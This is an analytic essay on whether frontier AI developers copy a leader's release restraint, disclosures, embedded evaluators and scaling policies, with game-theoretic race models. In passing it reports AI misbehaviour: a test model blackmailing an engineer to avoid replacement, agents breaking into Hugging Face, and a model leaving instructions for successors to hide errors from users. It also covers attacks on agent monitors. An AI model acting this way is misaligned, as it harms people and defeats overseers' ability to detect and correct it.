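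Both men assume that rivals copy the leader. To check this, we need cases in which followers could have chosen differently, and we need to rule out that they were responding to the same danger, a government or the public. If a follower cites the leader as its reason, or adopts a detail of the leader's approach that the danger doesn't require, that is good evidence of copying.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four sizes in February 2019. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, that month. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. During these nine months OpenAI and four research partners studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output.

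Other groups were building similar models and had to decide what to do with them:

| Group | 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | Released a chatbot demo but kept its large model back |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | May | Kept the larger versions back, gave them to researchers on request, and published them months later |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | Replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind |
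| AI21 Labs | August | Published only a version with 345 million parameters |
| Two students at Brown University | August | Published their replica of GPT-2 |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | Published its model with an analysis of its effects on society |
| Google (T5) | October | Published a model with 11 billion parameters |

AI21's decision is the clearest case of copying. The company set its limit at 345 million parameters because that was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT‑2", according to a statement that OpenAI quotes. The danger of fake news gives no reason to choose that particular size. Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers, so the debate that OpenAI had started also partly influenced his decision.

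The Grover team may have followed OpenAI's example, or both may have followed an older norm from computer security. OpenAI counted the team among those that had explicitly adopted an approach like its own. But Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed one of Grover's creators for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and found that the team justified publishing its work with arguments from computer security: attackers will build the tool anyway, defenders need to study it, and secrecy gives little protection. OpenAI had borrowed from the same field when it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public.

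People who wanted to publish at once used the same ideas. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he said they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness. One of the Brown students compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay in disclosing software flaws, which is often about one month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the comparison. A software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but there is no such fix for the public's tendency to believe well-written lies.

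They also reject the argument that a researcher may publish because somebody else soon will, and say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for a leader, whose choice is more likely than most to spread.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not stop Google from releasing a larger model. Google's T5 was about seven times the size of the full GPT-2 and came out about two weeks before it. By then OpenAI could no longer keep large models out of circulation, and by August it had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI said it finished its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the delay pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit to which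 OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment".

The Partnership on AI may have spread more caution than OpenAI's example did. OpenAI worked with the Partnership on publication norms, and Solaiman and colleagues mention that Salesforce tried out the resulting review process on its language model CTRL. Salesforce adopted OpenAI's practice of asking whether to publish, but reached a different decision.

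The later history is just as mixed. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own interface. AI21 and the Chinese company Inspur did the same with similar models, but a company that sells access has a commercial reason not to give the weights away. Other groups reacted to OpenAI's restrictions by sharing their models. In 2022, Meta's researchers released a comparable model to the research community and complained that restricted access had made such systems hard to study. An international group called BigScience also published one to change the status quo. When a leader restricts access, followers can respond by releasing their models more openly if they see the restriction as an attempt to keep control.

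Staged release can also fail because of a leak. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own computers, and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### ChatGPT, 2022–23

Anthropic had a chatbot before chatbots were widely known. In a 2025 talk, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences.

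Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had described publicly by January 2022 but not released. Iulia Turc, who had worked at Google Research, later said ethical concerns were the most important reason Google didn't release it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, in response to ChatGPT's success, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, based on LaMDA, and opened it to the public in March. Anthropic released Claude the same month.

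OpenAI's release is the strongest example of a release choice that changed what rivals did, and it made them hurry. The law and the dangers had changed little in those few months, so they can't explain why Google rushed. OpenAI led because it was the first to release such a model to the public, though its model may not have been better than Google's. People then expected every large AI company to have one.

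Anthropic's restraint, by contrast, had no apparent influence on others. Few outsiders knew about it, so it could not put pressure on OpenAI through recruits, customers or the press. A company that wants others to copy its caution has to tell them about it, which also reveals how much progress it has made.

Three years later, in December 2025, the positions had changed. Altman declared a code red at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important benchmarks, and he reportedly put advertising and other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. That does not show that OpenAI neglected safety, since a company can hurry in general and still hold back a particular model. In the same week, for example, Google released a version of Gemini 3 that it had delayed for safety evaluations.

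### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Amodei. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from public use altogether. The danger was more specific this time, because Mythos could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in nearly all important software.

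Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of about 50 members, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to everyone.

Amodei says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the first claim. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, so the company probably lost more in sales than in technical progress. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises two other possible motives. Calling a model "most dangerous" may have become a way of calling it "most powerful", and Anthropic may have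 lacked the computing power to offer so large a model to everyone.

OpenAI took similar steps within weeks. In April it said it would give a new cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. The same month it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which thezvi's *AI #164* describes as less capable than Mythos but under similar limits. The timing suggests that OpenAI was copying Anthropic. But OpenAI gave up less, because it restricted a specialised version and kept selling its main models, while Anthropic withheld its best general model.

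There is also some evidence that OpenAI was following its own policy. In the same week, it restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. The Mythos release had set no precedent in biology, so OpenAI may have decided independently to limit access to any model with dangerous specialist skills.

Government pressure can explain little of what happened in April, because the government's most drastic step came later. In June, the White House used export controls to force Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline after Amazon told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173*. He considers the decision mistaken because older models from Anthropic and OpenAI could easily find the same software flaws. But it showed every developer that the government might withdraw a model with strong cyber skills, so any limits that companies set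 after June might be a response to that.

Restricting access has little effect on developers that publish their weights. Constantin reports that in October, Anthropic said the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's delay gave defenders several months to prepare, but it did not create a norm that covered everyone able to build such a model. Tech Trenches writes that, despite the restrictions, unauthorised people also gained access to Mythos itself on the day Anthropic announced it.

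### GPT-6 Astra, 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it had judged to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI gives only a small approved group access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic had made a similar division between Fable and Mythos in June.

The similarity is striking, but OpenAI had at least three other reasons for its decision. Its own rules required stronger safeguards at the Critical level. The White House had just shown what could happen to a model whose safeguards it distrusted. And in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the company had direct experience of the danger. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other break-ins by AI models, which Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between late July and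 mid-September. Companies that have all had the same kind of accident may well adopt the same precaution without copying anyone.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's example may have made this easier, but Anthropic did not need to get the idea from a rival, because it had already done much the same with Mythos.

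Altman's response to Amodei's September essay is better evidence of influence. Amodei had promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. There was no such statement with Astra. OpenAI's decisions came after Mythos, the White House's intervention and the attack on Hugging Face, and we cannot tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most. We might be able to tell from internal records, particularly if they showed that OpenAI had planned before April to restrict Astra's cyber functions.

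## What the leader should disclose, and what disclosure can worsen

Rivals cannot copy precautions they don't know about, so a leader that wants them to be more careful has to disclose some information. It can disclose its safety practices, incidents, capabilities or methods. Rivals learn something different from each, and what they learn may make them less careful.

### What a follower learns

Suppose a follower learns that the leader tests every model for eight weeks. If the follower would rather be careful, it can now test for eight weeks too, without fearing that the leader is using the time to pull away. But if it badly wants to win, it now knows that it has eight weeks in which to overtake.

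An accident at the leading company is evidence about the technology as well as the company. A follower that trains similar systems in similar ways should worry more about its own systems. It gets this warning without the lawsuits and lost customers that the leader faces.

A follower can learn from the leader's capability figures how far behind it is. It may stop doing whatever it takes to win if the gap is large, but if it is closer than it thought, it may realise that skipping a few tests would put it ahead.

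When the leader publishes its methods, it changes what its rivals can do. A technique for detecting deceptive models makes safety work easier for every developer who reads about it, while a technique for faster training helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time to be careful. It is often difficult to publish safety methods without also revealing training methods, because a company can hardly explain how it monitors a training run without describing the run.

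### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, precautions lower a team's score and the highest score wins. They found that when rivalry is strong enough, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own capability and each other's.

Suppose that each of two teams has a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and that enmity is 1, so a team gains nothing from its rival's success. If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its capability. Take a team with a capability of 1.6. Its rival's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so if the team chooses a safety level s of at least 0.6, it wins with probability 1.6 − s. Its expected payoff is s(1.6 − s), which is highest when s is 0.8.

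If each team knows its own capability and its rival's, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

In the top row, the leader learns that its rival is right behind it and drops most of its precautions. In the bottom row, it learns that it is far enough ahead to take them all. Over all possible pairs, the chance of disaster averages 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. Sharing does more harm than good here because a leader that learns the race is close can lose nearly all its safety, while the gain from learning that it is far ahead is capped at complete safety. But this depends on the numbers, and if capabilities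 run only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, sharing lowers the average from 56% to 42%.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) objects that in this model even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. It adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in performance improves a team's chance of winning.

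Suppose a follower is 0.2 behind a leader and both have a safety of 0.6. If the follower cut its safety to 0.2, it would move 0.2 ahead. In a fully decisive race, the cut would raise its chance of winning from 0 to 100%. Its expected payoff, which is its chance of winning times its safety, would rise from 0 to 0.2, so it would make the cut. In a noisy race, the same cut might raise its chance of winning only from 45% to 55%. Its expected payoff would then fall from 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 to 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, so it would keep its safety at 0.6.

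As a race becomes less decisive, teams that can see each other's capability invest more in safety, unless they are nearly level. Teams that cannot see each other's capability never know whether they are nearly level, so they keep taking risks. Emery and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capability is more dangerous only in highly decisive races, and is often safer in moderately decisive ones. The gain in safety is partly offset because laggards, who take more risk, have a better chance of winning a less decisive race.

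They also consider races in which a loser's system, not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the teams know, because losers tend to be the teams that cut corners and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

A follower that knows nothing about its rival's progress may also overestimate it. Emery and colleagues think this happened in the Manhattan Project, when the United States put development before safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress.

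Competition among AI companies has not been decisive so far. First place has changed hands every few months, and the runner-up has kept a large business, so a leader that publishes its capabilities probably does more good than harm. That could change if companies came to believe that recursive self-improvement would make a lead of a few weeks permanent. Even a mistaken belief could have this effect, because the model's results depend on what the teams expect.

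### System cards and risk reports

Developers disclose most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Some also publish risk reports, which explain why the company thinks the danger from its systems is acceptable.

Disclosing a model's bad behavior can damage its developer's reputation. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one fictional test, the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it frequently threatened to expose him. Headlines focused on the blackmail, and some commentators said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a column in Fortune, suggested that the backlash could lead other developers to disclose less.

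Other developers were already disclosing less before the backlash. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its model card weeks later, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Fear of the backlash cannot explain these choices, but they suggest that Anthropic's openness had not yet made it the norm to publish long cards promptly.

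Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how much an outside reader can add. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research and decided that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research without fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that such an acceleration was under way. METR's *Updated Review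 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the argument rested substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. A rival reading such a report therefore has little means of judging whether to believe its conclusion.

A company can also publish a risk report without taking it seriously. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they wanted to, and he says the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and keeps another as its working policy.

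METR has tried a joint report, which takes less courage from each company than disclosing alone. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR then gave each company a private report and let it approve which of its non-public evidence would appear in the joint one. A follower risks less embarrassment when it appears alongside its rivals, but the public learns less because each company can withhold the non-public evidence that makes it look worst.

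### Disclosing incidents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers disclosed similar misbehaviour by their own models. Admitting a break-in is easier for the second company than for the first, because customers can no longer assume that only one firm has the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and mentioned that Anthropic had had less severe incidents. He gave the attack as one of two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down, so the public incident influenced at least what a rival's chief executive asked for.

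In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state is right, the suit may make every developer more careful. It may also lead them to keep fewer written records. A legislature could reduce that danger by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, so that companies are better off reporting promptly than waiting to be found out.

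The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how careful it is, because a company that looks harder finds more. Problems are also becoming harder to find. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, had left instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. METR's *Updates* list two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems the companies use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A follower with weaker monitoring than these two companies could honestly report no incidents because it had failed to detect them.

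A leader should disclose the details that help others find the same fault, such as what the agents did, which safeguard failed and how long the company took to notice. If it admits only that something went wrong, rivals have reason to worry but don't know what to fix. Companies can also share these details with one another privately.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its researchers had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff.

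The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true speedup between 1.3 and 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

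People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's productivity is not the company's. If an engineer writes code 12 times as fast but still waits a week for a training run, the project may hardly speed up.

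The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on others. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But automating more of the research could accelerate progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

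Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone fit a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration appears only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the speedup without those models, putting it at 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

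Disclosing the estimate let people outside Anthropic compare it with the company's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did so and thought the company had probably already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

It is less clear what rivals should conclude. Suppose a rival trails Anthropic by seven points on the index, or six months at the old rate of 14 points a year. If only Anthropic has doubled its speed, the gap will grow to 14 points in the next six months, and the rival may feel that it must act now or lose its chance. If the rival has also doubled its speed, the gap stays at seven points but amounts to only three months. The rival is then tempted to act because the gap looks easy to close.

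OpenAI and Google probably learned little from the estimate, because they can measure the same effect in their own laboratories. Governments, the public and companies further back learned more. thezvi reports that the estimate persuaded many observers that fully automated AI research is closer than they had thought. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later, and investors may have been attracted to a company improving twice as fast as a year earlier, even though that pace would alarm a regulator.

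Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. But he said that explaining the cause of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

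Disclosing the speed of progress but not the techniques behind it is reasonable in principle, because the public needs to know the speed, while the techniques would help every developer move faster. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would draw the same line, as McCandlish partly conceded when he also called the information commercially sensitive. The redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would most want in order to judge how long the acceleration will last. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

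### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his essay as saying they would work "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman replied on X that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

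The terms were harder to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on, according to a later Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

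Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The arrangement has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. McCandlish says METR's study of development speed was a separate project that began well before the September pledge, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

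OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

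The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives more of Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
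| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | OpenAI can limit access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, only redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
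| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's account may be the only evidence that managers ignored a warning.

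Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI has fallen far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's employees do not work under these restrictions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September, and thezvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

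By December, Anthropic had come close to providing the access it promised, at least for one evaluator, and OpenAI had done much less. But OpenAI did open its training data, source code and unreleased models to outsiders within about two months of a rival's promise to do something similar. This is some of the better evidence that a leader's example can influence a competitor, though the White House Accord and the Hugging Face attack were also pushing OpenAI toward openness.

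### Why rivals need somebody to check

A rival gains little from a promise it cannot verify. Suppose the rival earns 3 if both companies are careful, 0 if it is careful while the leader secretly rushes, and 2 if it rushes, whatever the leader does. It should be careful only if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If it starts with an estimate of 50% and the promise doesn't change that estimate, it rushes, even if both companies would like to be careful.

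Now an evaluator inspects the leader and gives it a clean report. If a careful leader always passes and a careless one passes a quarter of the time, the follower's confidence that the leader is careful rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, which is high enough for the follower to be careful too. If poor access means a careless leader passes 60% of the time, the follower's confidence rises only to about 62%, and it still rushes. Partial access may therefore not change how rivals behave, even when the evaluators do useful work inside the company.

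Evaluators can also help the leader prove good practice without giving away its methods. To know whether the leader really ran its tests, a rival needs a verdict from somebody it trusts, but it doesn't need the training data. METR keeps its Anthropic team separate enough that colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic still withholds most details of its architecture, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. This caution has some basis, as METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key was only for public models and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

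Trust in the verdict depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic says its evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to let in, and an evaluator that causes trouble may not be invited back. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, who, as Karpf pointed out, don't need an invitation. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would also cover the followers that have so far let nobody in.

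### Do leaders disclose more than followers?

Two indexes compare companies, and they measure different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 facts, with one point for each fact a developer makes public. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic gets a point for describing how it acquires its training data. In the December 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points, though it was far from the frontier, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The large frontier companies were in the middle.

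Independent experts grade how companies manage risk for the AI Safety Index. They use public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) describes as a chance for a company to showcase its practices. In the winter 2025 edition, the front-runners did best. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies received a D or slightly lower.

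Leaders therefore scored higher on managing risk but not on transparency in general. Being ahead may give a company the money and staff to do safety work, or Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may simply have cared about it before they were ahead. A single year's ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations. IBM's score can be explained by its business customers, who want to know where the training data came from, and by its having fewer frontier secrets to protect. A company can also raise its score on the Transparency Index by publishing more about its data, without spending any more time testing its models.

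## Shared thresholds and promises that depend on rivals

An evaluator inside a company can confirm that the company is careful today. Rivals also need to know how it will act next year, when it may be closer to a more dangerous system and have more to gain by rushing. Companies can agree on this in advance by setting a shared threshold, a level of capability or risk at which several developers will all apply the same safeguards or halt. A conditional commitment is less demanding, because it binds a company only if a stated condition holds, usually that its rivals do the same.

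### What a shared threshold needs

Suppose three developers agree not to train any model beyond a certain level of capability until they can reliably tell when such a model is deceiving them. A follower could still cut corners on its way to the limit, but it couldn't use the time it saved to overtake the leader, because all three would have to stop there until they produced the same evidence. The fastest way past the limit would be to learn to detect deception, so for a while the companies would compete on safety research.

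An agreement like this has four parts:

- A trigger that outsiders can measure. If companies agree to stop when their models become "dangerous", each can decide that its own model is not.
- A required response, such as a halt to training or a specific set of safeguards.
- A way to check whether a company has reached the trigger and responded, which is one of the main uses of embedded evaluators.
- A cost for breach that outweighs what a company gains by ignoring the limit. This could be a fine or a ban on release, or rivals could simply stop complying.

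A shared limit burdens the leader more than its followers, because the leader reaches it first and may lose its whole lead while it waits for them to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader accepts this because it expects its rival to slow down once they are level. A real leader will want the limit set far ahead of its current AI system, while a follower may want it just ahead of the leader's, and both can present their preference as a judgement about safety.

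A trigger also gives a developer close to the limit a reason to score low on tests, whereas developers normally want high scores. Evaluators then have to look for abilities that the company has hidden or failed to find, which is harder than catching an exaggerated claim.

### Turning a dilemma into a coordination problem

The table below gives invented payoffs for two companies over one year.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
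|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| Company rushes | Company 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by rushing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both rush and earn 1 each.

Now suppose each company promises to be careful as long as the other is, and to start rushing as soon as it discovers a breach. If discovery takes four months, a company that cheats earns at a yearly rate of 4 for those months and 1 after that, for a total of 2 over the year. The company it cheats earns nothing for four months and then earns at a rate of 1, for a total of about 0.7.

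| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival rushes from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the promise | 3 each | Company 0.7, rival 2 |
| Company rushes from the start | Company 2, rival 0.7 | 1 each |

The company now does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Both companies can be careful without either wanting to cheat, but they can also get stuck rushing because neither wants to be careful alone.

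Which of these happens depends on how much the companies trust each other, and they need less trust if they can discover a breach quickly.

| Time to discover a breach | A cheat earns | How sure a company must be that its rival will keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | More than 10% |
| 4 months | 2 | More than 25% |
| 6 months | 2.5 | More than 50% |
| 8 months | 3 | Certainty is not enough |

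Once rivals take eight months to discover a breach, a company that cheats earns as much as one that keeps its word, so the promise no longer gives anyone a reason to be careful. A delay this long is realistic, because if a developer secretly trains a model beyond the limit and uses it only for its own research, rivals may not find out until it releases a product.

False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If each month brings a 5% chance that one company wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the agreement has a 46% chance of collapsing within a year even though both have complied.

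With more companies, it matters how many rivals must slow down before the leader has to. Suppose a leader has five rivals and each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others. If the leader promises to slow down only when all five do, there is a 33% chance that it will have to. If the promise requires only four, the chance rises to 74%.

In June 2026, according to Scientific American, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties, and said the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes this as a promise that applied only if every rival joined, and so "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This criticism is unfair if the condition covers only the few leading companies, but it is a good reason to name them, since otherwise a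 developer can always excuse itself by pointing to a company that has not joined.

### Scaling policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the security and safeguards required for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy bound only Anthropic, which judged its own compliance.

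OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amodei counts on rivals copying Anthropic in this way, but Anthropic was not the only influence on them. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted such policies, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

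In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

This was the widest agreement on thresholds that AI companies had made, but each company chose its own threshold. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the agreement set no penalty for a breach. Zhipu may have kept its promise when it later released GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking skills, because Zhipu decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

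### How the promises loosened

The scaling policies had exceptions from the beginning, and the exceptions grew.

| Date | Company | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
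| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Might make some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead |

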